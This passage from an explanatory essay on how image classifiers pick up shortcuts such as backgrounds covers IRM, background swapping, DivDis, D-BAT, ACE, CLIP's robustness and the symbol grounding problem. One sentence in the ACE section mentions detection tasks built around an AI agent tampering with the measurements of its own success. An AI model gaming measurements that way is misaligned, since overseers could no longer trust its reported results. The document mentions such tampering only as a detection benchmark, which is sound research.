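| shape | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

If the sets are the same size, ordinary training on the pooled photos still follows the grass, which is right 92% of the time. But no single weight for grass is best in both places, so IRM favours a rule that uses shape alone. In practice, it adds a penalty to the loss:

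Σ over environments *e* of [ *L*(*e*) + λ (∂*L*(*e*)/∂*s*)² ],

where *s* is a number that multiplies the network's output and is fixed at 1. If changing *s* slightly would lower the loss in one environment, the final layer is not the best one there, and the penalty is positive.

The method works only if the environments differ in how well grass predicts the label. If grass predicts every label correctly in both the park and the town, a grass rule is the best possible rule in each, and the penalty does not rule it out.

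Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop IRM, compared it with other methods in 2020 using DomainBed, a testing framework with seven image collections. When they tuned all the methods under the same conditions, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also pointed out a problem with choosing a method's settings. Accuracy on photos from the training environments does not show which settings will work elsewhere, and using labelled photos from the new environment gives the method information it is supposed to do without.

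Most of DomainBed's collections vary the style or location without tying one background to each class, so the result might not apply to strong shortcuts. Roder and Schweighofer came closer to testing strong shortcuts with Spawrious, the collection of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. They did not test IRM, but they included correlation alignment (CORAL), which pushes a network's features to vary together in the same way across environments. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.5 points below ordinary training to 8.5 points above it. On Waterbirds without the exceptions, CORAL scored 22.0%, 11 points below ordinary training.

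The details of ordinary training can matter more than the choice of a special method. On the easy one-to-one version of Spawrious, ordinary training averaged 93.3% with Roder and Schweighofer's settings, compared with 89.7% for the best special method in Lynch and colleagues' original experiments. With Roder and Schweighofer's settings, ordinary training also beat the older special methods on most other versions. This supports DomainBed's main lesson, that new methods should be compared with a carefully tuned ordinary network.

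### Marking where the dog is

A person can also tell the network which part of each picture the label refers to. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, AutoBackSwap, does this in three steps:

1. A small network, the detector, learns to separate the animal from its background. For Waterbirds, one person divided each of 287 photos into a 16 by 16 grid and marked the squares that contained part of the bird, which took a little over four hours. The detector then did the same for the other photos.
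2. A second program removes the bird from each photo and fills the hole to make a complete background.
3. During training, the method pastes each bird onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class, after slightly changing the bird's size, position and angle.

With two classes, a waterbird now appears on a background from the waterbird photos about half the time and on one from the landbird photos about half the time. A rule that relies on the background is then right only about half the time, even if it fitted every original photo. Nobody has to record the backgrounds, because the class label is a good guide to the background when the two are strongly correlated.

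AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.0% with the exceptions and 92.2% without them. A 2021 method by Chang and colleagues scored 85.7% with them and 79.1% without. That method needs an exact outline of the bird in every training photo. It also adds images with the bird removed, and trains the network to give their original labels a lower probability. When Roder and Schweighofer replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer and trained without the exceptions, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8%, Chang and colleagues' method scored 45.5%, and every other method scored below 22%. They did not retune the methods for the transformer.

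The quality of the filled-in backgrounds made little difference. Filling the hole with the photo's average colour scored within a few points of the full method. Mistakes in the marks mattered more, mainly when they left out parts of the bird. Marking every square that touched the bird reduced accuracy slightly, while marking only the squares entirely inside it reduced accuracy a lot, perhaps because that cuts off legs, beaks and the edges of wings.

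Roder and Schweighofer tried stronger general-purpose augmentation: changing colours, blending pairs of photos, and pasting a rectangle from one photo into another. On Waterbirds without the exceptions, these changes lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 33.4% to 15.9%. They suspect that the changes made the network rely more on backgrounds. One plausible reason is that pasting mixes the labels in proportion to area, so a rectangle of lawn from a dog photo counts as partly "dog".

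The next table gives worst-group accuracy for the dog breeds in Spawrious.

| Version | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues' method | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 89.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 45.2% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| one-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 64.5% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
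| many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 49.8% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 39.1% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

Group DRO beat ordinary training on all three one-to-one versions, where all four breeds share a background, which partly breaks the correlation. It did worse than ordinary training on all three many-to-many versions, which have no such background. The two methods that separate the dog from its background helped most on the many-to-many versions, but on the hardest version both still misclassified about a third of the worst group. AutoBackSwap did not help on the easy one-to-one version.

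The marks add little data but a great deal of information, because marking the squares that contain a dog requires already knowing what a dog is. In the Spawrious experiments, this knowledge came from SAM 3, a large model that outlines whatever a prompt names, rather than from a person. Roder and Schweighofer gave it the word "dog" and used its outlines to make coarse marks for 400 images. These marks helped the classifier learn to ignore the background.

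Background swapping also has no effect on shortcuts within the animal's outline. If every dog in the collection wears a collar and no other animal does, the collar moves with the dog to the new background, so a classifier can still use it to identify dogs. Roder and Schweighofer warn that their method does not deal with misleading foreground features, including texture.

### Unlabelled photos from the new place

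Often nobody has noticed that the dogs in the labelled photos wear collars, so nobody thinks to photograph a dog without one. Unlabelled photos from where the classifier will be used can still show that dogs and collars occur separately. Several methods use such photos to find more than one rule that fits the original labels, and leave the choice between the rules for later.

One of these is DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) presented in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses a single network with two final layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Both heads have to fit the labelled photos. On the unlabelled photos, training pushes their outputs to be statistically independent by minimising their mutual information:

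*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) ) ].

Here *a* and *b* are the labels from the two heads, and the sum covers all four combinations. *I* is zero if one head's label gives no information about the other's. If each head labels half the photos "dog" and the two always agree, *I* is ln 2, or about 0.69. It has the same value if they always disagree, because a head that outputs the opposite of the grass rule still depends only on the grass. Another term keeps each head from giving nearly all the unlabelled photos the same label.

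Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were completely correlated in the labelled photos. The better head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, while the better of two ordinary networks, trained separately, reached about 35%. Training several ordinary networks did not help because they all tended to learn the background.

*Agree to Disagree* describes a similar method, D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) developed at about the same time. It trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a second one to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled photos. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities for "dog", the added loss for each unlabelled photo is

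−ln [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two labels differ. Pagliardini and colleagues train the networks one after the other because training them together was unstable.

The two methods make different assumptions about the unlabelled photos. D-BAT's loss is lowest when the two rules disagree on every photo, which would be right if every photo showed either a dog or grass, but not both. DivDis assumes the rules are independent, so if half the photos show dogs and half show grass, the rules disagree on half of them. In ordinary use, a far smaller share of photos may show a dog without grass or grass without a dog.

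### ACE, step by step

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) try to avoid such strict assumptions. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Concept extrapolation is Armstrong's term for extending a concept to an environment where rules that used to agree give different answers. Like DivDis, ACE uses two heads that share the earlier layers of a network. The user sets a minimum share of unlabelled photos on which the heads should disagree.

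Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled photos and the user sets the minimum to 10%. In the basic version, each training step works as follows:

1. Both heads label the labelled photos, and the usual cross-entropy loss penalises their mistakes.
2. For every unlabelled photo, the program computes *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), the probability that head 1 gives "dog" and head 2 "non-dog". It also computes (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂, the probability of the reverse.
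3. It selects the 50 photos with the highest values of *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) and the 50 with the highest values of (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂.
4. For the first 50, it adds the average of −ln *p*₁ − ln(1 − *p*₂) to the loss. For the other 50, it adds the average of −ln(1 − *p*₁) − ln *p*₂. The remaining 900 photos add nothing.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the program makes a new selection at the next step.

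The table shows four unlabelled photos with made-up probabilities from early in training.

| Photo | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) | (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| dog on sand | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| goat on grass | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| cat on a sofa | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If the program selects one photo for each kind of disagreement, it picks the dog on sand and the goat on grass. The added loss then amplifies a small difference that the heads already had. It pushes head 1 towards "dog" for the dog on sand and "non-dog" for the goat, and pushes head 2 the opposite way. Head 1 comes to classify by the animal and head 2 by the grass, although nobody has labelled either photo.

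The program works with small batches of photos and gradually raises the minimum from zero. If one kind of disagreement is much more common than the other in a collection, the program can select the most likely disagreements of both kinds together instead of taking equal numbers of each.

The minimum must not exceed the rate at which the two rules actually disagree. If the animal and grass rules differ on 100 of the 1,000 photos and the user demands 500 disagreements, one of the heads has to depart from its rule on at least 400 photos. If the user demands 100 or fewer, two heads that follow the rules perfectly can have a loss of zero. Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE allows this zero loss whenever the minimum is low enough for each kind of disagreement. With two rules, DivDis allows it only when the rules are independent, and D-BAT only when they always disagree.

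The experiments mostly match the theory. Daniels and colleagues used six collections with complete correlations: four of images or simple points, one of portraits and one of text. They varied the rate of disagreement from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10% and got worse as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more and poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%.

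They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds photos, where the correlation is incomplete. The table shows how well the heads learned to recognise the bird and the background.

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

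ACE and DivDis were about equally good at recognising birds, but ACE separated out the background much more cleanly. These scores are not directly comparable with Roder and Schweighofer's, whose ordinary network already had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on two text tasks in which a classifier must tell real successes from cases where an AI agent tampered with the measurements of success. ACE did better than DivDis and the simple baselines, but worse than a method that looks for measurements that contradict each other.

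The user still has to choose a suitable minimum. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of values and choosing the highest one that doesn't noticeably raise the loss on held-out photos, which requires no new labels. This signal was strong for artificial collections and moderate for realistic ones. They describe their cut-off as somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the test results. They also acknowledge that the heads can satisfy the loss by disagreeing about something irrelevant. For example, one head might follow dogs and the other might follow dogs except in photos taken at night, so neither would isolate the grass.

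### Somebody still has to choose

When one head follows the animal and the other follows the grass, both fit every original label, and the unlabelled photos don't favour either. Someone has to say which head identifies dogs. The published accuracies assume that this choice is correct. Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to determine which head followed the bird and which followed the background.

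Choosing between the heads can take few labels. Lee and colleagues asked for labels only on the photos where the heads disagreed most, and found that 16 were enough to pick the better of two heads. On images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, a single label was enough. Labelling random photos is less efficient, because the heads may agree on most of them. If they disagree on 10% of photos, there is a 19% chance that they agree on all 16 randomly chosen photos.

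DivDis also needs fewer labels than ordinary retraining. On Waterbirds and a collection of portraits, both with complete correlations, DivDis with four labels from the new environment did better than DFR or ordinary training with 128. DivDis used the labels only to choose between the two rules its heads had already learned, while the other methods had to learn a rule from the labels.

A person can even choose the right head without labelling any photos from the new environment. Lee and colleagues highlighted the parts of an image that each head used, and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the labels are about vehicles can then choose the second head. As with the marks on the bird photos, this information comes from someone who already has the concept.

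Another option is to keep both heads and treat their disagreement as a warning. The classifier would then label a dog on grass automatically, but a person would check a goat on grass. This helps only where the heads have learned to rely on different features. If both rely on collars, they would give no warning about a wolf wearing one.

### The right unlabelled photos

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined how DivDis and D-BAT depend on the unlabelled photos and on the network. One experiment varied how often the digit and the vehicle agreed in the unlabelled images. Each method did well when this rate was close to the one it assumes, but accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points when it was further away. When the digit and the vehicle always agreed, accuracy fell to chance, because such images cannot distinguish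 the two rules. ACE, a later method, partly answers this criticism because it needs only a minimum rate, but its results also fell when that minimum was far from the true rate.

The starting network mattered almost as much. Benoit and colleagues tested networks with different designs and earlier training on Waterbirds and on a collection of household objects. The second-best network scored up to 20 points lower than the best, and a network's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would do.

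The best choice of network can also depend on the unlabelled photos. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train a ResNet-18 and a simpler network without convolution, keeping the labelled photos fixed and using different sets of unlabelled ones. With one set, the simpler network scored 89.2% and the ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With another, the simpler network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers constructed the sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

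In the experiments, adding heads or networks to go from two rules to five brought no meaningful improvement, although a larger set might seem more likely to include the right rule. Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone does not guarantee that any of the rules is right. With *N* unlabelled photos, as many as 2*N* − 1 labellings can differ from one another on at least half the photos without any of them being right about more than half.

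A method that selects only for variety can miss the correct labelling. In the smallest example, there are two photos, both of dogs, and the method could return all three wrong labellings: "dog, non-dog", "non-dog, dog" and "non-dog, non-dog". Any two of these differ on at least one photo. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE often do better because neural networks tend to learn rules based on features such as animals and backgrounds. These methods therefore rely on an inductive bias, as ordinary training does.

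A developer can also choose the biases. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one network on outlines drawn by an edge-detection program, and another that could use only small patches of each photo. The two networks made different mistakes. Jain and colleagues then had them label unlabelled photos, and trained both further on the labels that either one was most confident about. Finally, they trained an ordinary network on the combined labels.

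With only 100 labelled photos per class from CIFAR-10, the final network scored 74.3%. The same procedure with two ordinary networks gave 65.1%. Jain and colleagues report that combining outlines and patches can also steer networks away from a misleading correlation found in the labelled photos but not in the unlabelled ones. This works when one network can correct the other. If both the outlines and the patches show the grass, both networks can learn the same shortcut and reinforce each other's mistakes.

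## Do billions of captioned images supply the concept?

Adding exceptions, marks or unlabelled photos fixes one collection at a time. Another approach is to train on images from so many places that few shortcuts work in all of them. Labelling hundreds of millions of photos by hand would cost far too much, but many images on the web already have captions.

### From labels to captions

The best-known network of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For variety, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each.

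CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training compares the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It takes a batch of *N* images with their captions and computes the similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) of every image *i* to every caption *j*. The loss for image *i* is

−ln [ *e*^(*k s*(*i*, *i*)) / Σⱼ *e*^(*k s*(*i*, *j*)) ],

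where *k* is a number that the network also learns. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. A matching formula compares each caption with all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

Suppose a batch includes images captioned "dog on sand", "dog on grass" and "goat on grass". A network that detects only grass cannot tell the last two apart, and one that detects only the animal cannot tell the first two apart. To match all three captions to their images, a network has to represent the animal and the ground separately, which labels of "dog" and "non-dog" never require.

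After training, CLIP can classify images without labelled examples (zero-shot classification). The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a goat", and the program picks the one most similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.28 and 0.24 and *k* is 100, the softmax formula gives "dog" a probability of about 98%. Someone who wants to exclude foxes can add "a photo of a fox" without collecting any photos of foxes. But the program still picks a caption when none of them fits the image.

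The wording matters because a class name can be ambiguous. "Boxer" might mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and adding "a type of pet" helps the network match the intended meaning. Writing "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, partly because web captions are rarely a single word.

A name can also identify a concept better than a few photos can. On average over 20 collections, zero-shot CLIP, given only the class names, did as well as a classifier trained on CLIP's features with four labelled photos per class. Radford and colleagues explain that a few photos fit many hypotheses, while a name specifies the concept directly. The name works only because the captions CLIP was trained on had already linked it to suitable images.

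People use examples differently from CLIP. Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog in 3,669 photos. They averaged 54% without examples and 76% after seeing one photo of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, presumably because many of the captions it was trained on name breeds. But when the researchers built CLIP's classifier from a few labelled photos instead of the class names, its accuracy usually fell.

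### What CLIP achieved in 2021

The table compares CLIP with Noisy Student, one of the strongest ImageNet networks of the time. The middle column shows CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Test | CLIP, class names only | CLIP, final layer trained on ImageNet | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
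| ObjectNet | 72.3% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points worse than Noisy Student on ImageNet but better on unusual views, renditions and sketches. Compared with ImageNet networks of similar accuracy, the CLIP models reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. Newer networks have beaten these scores, but the comparison started a debate about what made CLIP more robust.

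Training the final layer on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points and slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted sets. The extra training may have taught the model patterns that hold only in ImageNet. Radford and colleagues considered this explanation but said they had no confident answer.

### Captions or variety?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in the size and variety of its training set, its use of language and its loss function. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations separately. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a network exceeds the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score:

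effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet networks. This prevents a network from seeming robust just because it is more accurate everywhere.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos from Flickr. They trained one network on the photos with this text and another on the same photos with ordinary class labels. The network trained with text was no more robust than the other. In a second experiment, they trained a network on 15 million captioned photos from a different collection, first using the images alone, then searching the captions for class names and using any matches as labels. This network had no language model but performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method.

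Dataset size alone could not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that nearly all of CLIP's advantage came from the variety of its images. Captions help indirectly, by allowing training on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

This result is consistent with the example of the three captions, which help only because the images show dogs and grass separately. When two things always appear together in the images, captions cannot separate them any more than labels can.

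*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this conclusion, as it also reports that CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet photos are not robust. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage was mostly confined to natural shifts, such as new photos and drawings. On the benchmark's other tests, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard networks.

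### Removing drawings from the web

A varied collection might teach a network more general features, or it might just contain images like those in the tests. Radford and colleagues searched 35 test collections for exact copies of training images and found that the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, so they are not the main explanation. But training images that resemble the test drawings could still help.

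Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed such look-alikes and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million captioned web images from LAION, a public collection, and added ImageNet's training photos. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet photo and deleted every web image that was even more similar to the drawing. The remaining web images were no more similar to the test drawings than ImageNet's photos were.

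This removed 8.3 million images, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. A similar experiment with ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Most of CLIP's advantage therefore did not depend on close matches to the test images.

However, many drawings remained in the collection. To remove all such images, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photos from renditions, such as sketches and paintings. They counted images that preserved fine texture as photos and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Using the classifier, they found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal of look-alikes were renditions.

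The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on several photo tests and several rendition tests, from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Photo tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photos and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

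Removing the renditions more than halved accuracy on drawings and other renditions, while accuracy on photos rose slightly. The classifier was strict but not perfect, so some renditions probably remained among the photos, and a perfect filter might have lowered the 17.8% further.

The two studies are compatible if a network can combine what it learns from different images. After training on photos of dogs and sketches of cats, it might recognise a sketch of a dog. Removing only the look-alikes leaves many sketches of other things to learn from, but removing all renditions does not. The 2023 study raised this possibility without testing it. The later study found that networks trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so at least some of what they learned from photos carried over to drawings.

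Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the loss to persist in larger collections, because the ratio between the two networks' scores on renditions stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. This is reasonable evidence, but the Perception Encoder model was trained on 5.4 billion images, almost a hundred times their largest set.

### When the background contradicts the bird

Drawings test whether a network can do without its usual cues, but an image in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer is a harder test. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models on such images without training them on Waterbirds or Spawrious. The models were a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images; Qwen3-VL, a general model that answers written questions about images; and SAM 3, the outlining model that supplied marks for the researchers' background-swapping experiments.

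| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious, worst group in each of six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 79.6% to 92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 51.2% to 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.5% | 70.6% | 72.8% to 85.7% |

On Waterbirds, CLIP and SAM 3 each did worse than random guessing in their worst group. CLIP scored slightly below the 33.4% of the ResNet-50 trained only on images that followed the background rule.

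The models received different instructions, which explains part of the difference in their scores. CLIP had only the class names. SAM 3 outlined whatever matched each name, and the class with the larger outlined area became its answer. Qwen3-VL received a question about the species and the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer." Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance drops significantly without this instruction, but they don't give the lower score. The 39-point gap between Qwen3-VL and CLIP therefore doesn't measure how much better Qwen3-VL ignores backgrounds without being told to.

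Writing the one-sentence instruction takes much less work than marking the bird photos, but both require someone who already knows that the background is misleading.

The class names may also have put CLIP at a disadvantage. "Waterbird" could describe a species or a bird that happens to be on water, and "landbird" is a rare word in captions. If CLIP tended to choose one word over the other, its worst-group accuracy would be low even if the background had no effect. The two published scores are consistent with either explanation. A better test would use captions such as "a photo of a mallard" and then sort the predicted species into waterbirds and landbirds.

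CLIP did much better with dogs. In the worst group, it beat every specially trained classifier on three of the six versions of Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because dogs are common in web collections and breeds are not strongly tied to backgrounds there. But ducks usually appear on or near water. Radford and colleagues had warned that a zero-shot model can still use a misleading correlation if it holds in both the training images and the test. In Waterbirds' worst group, the usual correlation between bird and background is reversed, so a model that learned it from the web would make mistakes.

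### A dog with five legs

A model can also recognise the animal correctly and then describe it wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used altered pictures of familiar subjects to test models that answer questions about images. For one task, the researchers generated pictures of 68 mammals and 23 birds, each with one extra leg, and asked the models to count the legs. They used three image sizes to check whether resolution mattered, for a total of 273 pictures. An extra leg is a cleaner test than a missing one, which could just be hidden from view.

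The models were strongly biased towards the usual number. A model would answer "four" for a five-legged dog if it identified the animal and recalled how many legs dogs usually have, without counting. This shortcut is nearly always right on ordinary photos, since almost all dogs have four legs. Training images therefore do little to teach a model to count, however many of them there are.

The mistake shows that the models can rely on what is typical of dogs when asked about a particular dog. It does not show that they lack the concept, because the five-legged dog is still a dog. The models tested in 2025 are no longer the best available, so the result does not measure current ones. But researchers were still studying the problem in May 2026, when *CounterCount* (2026) aimed to diagnose the same kind of bias in how models count the parts of things.

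### Teaching networks which things are alike

Captions provide names but only indirect information about which things people consider similar. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) adds this information directly by using odd-one-out judgements, in which people see three images and choose the one that belongs least with the others.

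Suppose the images show a Komondor, a beagle and a mop. Most people would pick the mop, but a network that relies on texture might pick the beagle. The usual way to turn a network's similarities into a choice is

*P*(mop is the odd one out) = *e*^*s*(Komondor, beagle) / Σ *e*^*s*(pair),

where *s* is the similarity of a pair and the sum covers all three pairs. With made-up similarities of 2 for the two dogs, 3 for the Komondor and the mop, and 0 for the beagle and the mop, the network picks the mop with a probability of 26%. If training raises the similarity of the two dogs to 4, the probability becomes 72%.

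Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher network to imitate people's choices, used it to predict those choices for many more images than people could judge, and adjusted existing networks to match the predictions. The adjusted networks matched people's choices more closely, both on fine distinctions and on broad ones such as animal versus object, and generalised better under distribution shift. Some of the original networks had already trained on very large collections of images, but that had not been enough to give them a human sense of similarity.

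### Has the gap closed or moved?

The best evidence that breadth closes the gap is the experiment that removed look-alikes of the test drawings from CLIP's training images. With the remaining images no closer to the drawings than ImageNet's, CLIP scored about 30 points more than would be expected of an ImageNet network. The variety of its training images had helped it recognise unfamiliar drawings. CLIP's results on Spawrious also show that a broadly trained network can recognise dogs against misleading backgrounds better than networks trained specifically to do so.

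The experiment that removed whole styles from the training data is the best evidence that broader data only changes which images a model fails on. Tens of millions of photos did not make up for the missing drawings. Radford and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the original CLIP, which scored 88% on a standard test of handwritten digits, while a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels scored 92.5%. They searched CLIP's 400 million training images and found almost none that resembled the digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that it relies on training images so varied that nearly every new image will resemble one of them.

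Even a much larger collection of images can miss unusual cases, depending on how rare they are. A case that makes up one in a million web images will appear about 400 times in a random sample of 400 million. One that makes up one in ten billion has only a 4% chance of appearing at all in a sample of that size, and a 42% chance in a sample of 5.4 billion. These figures are not a strict limit, because a network can sometimes handle a case it has never seen by combining features from other images.

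On balance, the evidence suggests that a broader range of training images greatly reduces the problem for dogs but does not eliminate it. The web shows dogs in so many places and styles that grass is no longer a good predictor of a dog. Failures are more likely where web images follow a strong pattern, such as ducks appearing on water, or where the web has few images of the relevant kind. A developer whose camera produces images unlike those on the web still needs labelled photos from that camera, at least to test the classifier.

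## When is a network's "dog" output about dogs?

Suppose a broadly trained network labelled dogs and non-dogs correctly on every possible test. Its output would still be a number between 0 and 1, and we could ask what makes that number stand for dogs, or for anything at all. Philosophers asked the same question about words and thoughts long before image classifiers existed. A good answer also has to explain mistakes, because a fox that triggers the output "dog" is an error only if the output means "dog".

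### From symbols to things

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A symbol here is an arbitrary mark, such as the letters d-o-g, that a program handles by its shape alone. In *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition* (1992), Harnad compares a system made only of symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters the learner does not understand. A Chinese speaker could interpret the entries, but then the meaning would come from the speaker, not the dictionary.

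Harnad's solution starts with sensory input, such as the image that a dog casts on the retina. Copies of such images are enough for judging how alike two things look, but not for naming them, because no two views of a dog are the same. A learning mechanism therefore has to find the features that stay constant across dogs and distinguish them from anything the learner might confuse with them. It learns these features from labelled examples and corrections, and an arbitrary name then attaches to them. Harnad proposes neural networks as a natural candidate for this mechanism.

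Grounded names can then combine into new ones. A robot that recognises horses and stripes could use the description "zebra = horse & stripes" to identify the first zebra it meets. Harnad accepts that the features are provisional, since they depend on which alternatives the learner has encountered. A horse with painted stripes would force a revision. By the same reasoning, features that separate dogs from cats could ground "dog" until the learner has to tell dogs from foxes.

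Christiansen and Chater (1993) reply in *Symbol Grounding* that this is the philosophers' old problem of reference under a new name, and that its difficulties remain unsolved. In an experiment that Harnad describes, small networks learned to divide eight lines into "short" and "long", and one version received the fourth line as the code 00010000. One difficulty, they point out, is that people can always reinterpret inputs that a programmer has prepared in this way. The same code could stand for the fourth day of the week, and the network would behave identically.

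Photos are less open to this objection, because light from a real dog helps to produce them. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993), Harnad similarly argues that a network does connect a name to a thing if its inputs are sensory projections of real objects and it learns their constant features. But he adds that such a network would be only "a static sensory classifying device", one component of a larger system that would also have to combine names into statements and deal with the world as people do. He thinks this larger system would probably have meanings of its own, but he does not claim that grounding guarantees them.

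### A fox at dusk

The second difficulty that Christiansen and Chater raise is error. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" for 500 of 1,000 images. Of these, 480 show dogs and 20 show foxes at dusk, and none of the other images show dogs or foxes. The output matches the category "dog" on 980 images and the category "dog or fox at dusk" on all 1,000. If an output means whatever it correlates with, "dog or fox at dusk" is the better candidate for its meaning, and the classifier has made no mistakes.

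The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement). It applies equally to theories on which a thought means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also uses the example of a fox that someone takes for a dog. A critic can add the cause of any error to the meaning, so that it no longer counts as an error.

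Christiansen and Chater, following Fodor, object to counting only what happens in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. They argue that nobody can say which conditions are good without first knowing the concept. For example, daylight is best for detecting dogs, but dusk is better for detecting the category "dog or fox at dusk", because both kinds of member can appear then. The encyclopedia adds that the output might mean "dog in good light" even if only dogs trigger it in good light.

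### Meaning fixed during training

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske suggested that a concept gets its content while someone is learning it. During the learning period, a teacher's corrections train the learner to apply a symbol only to the right things. Afterwards the symbol keeps that meaning, so the learner can misapply it. This account seems to suit a dog classifier well. No fox triggered "dog" in the training photos, so if one does later, the output is a mistake.

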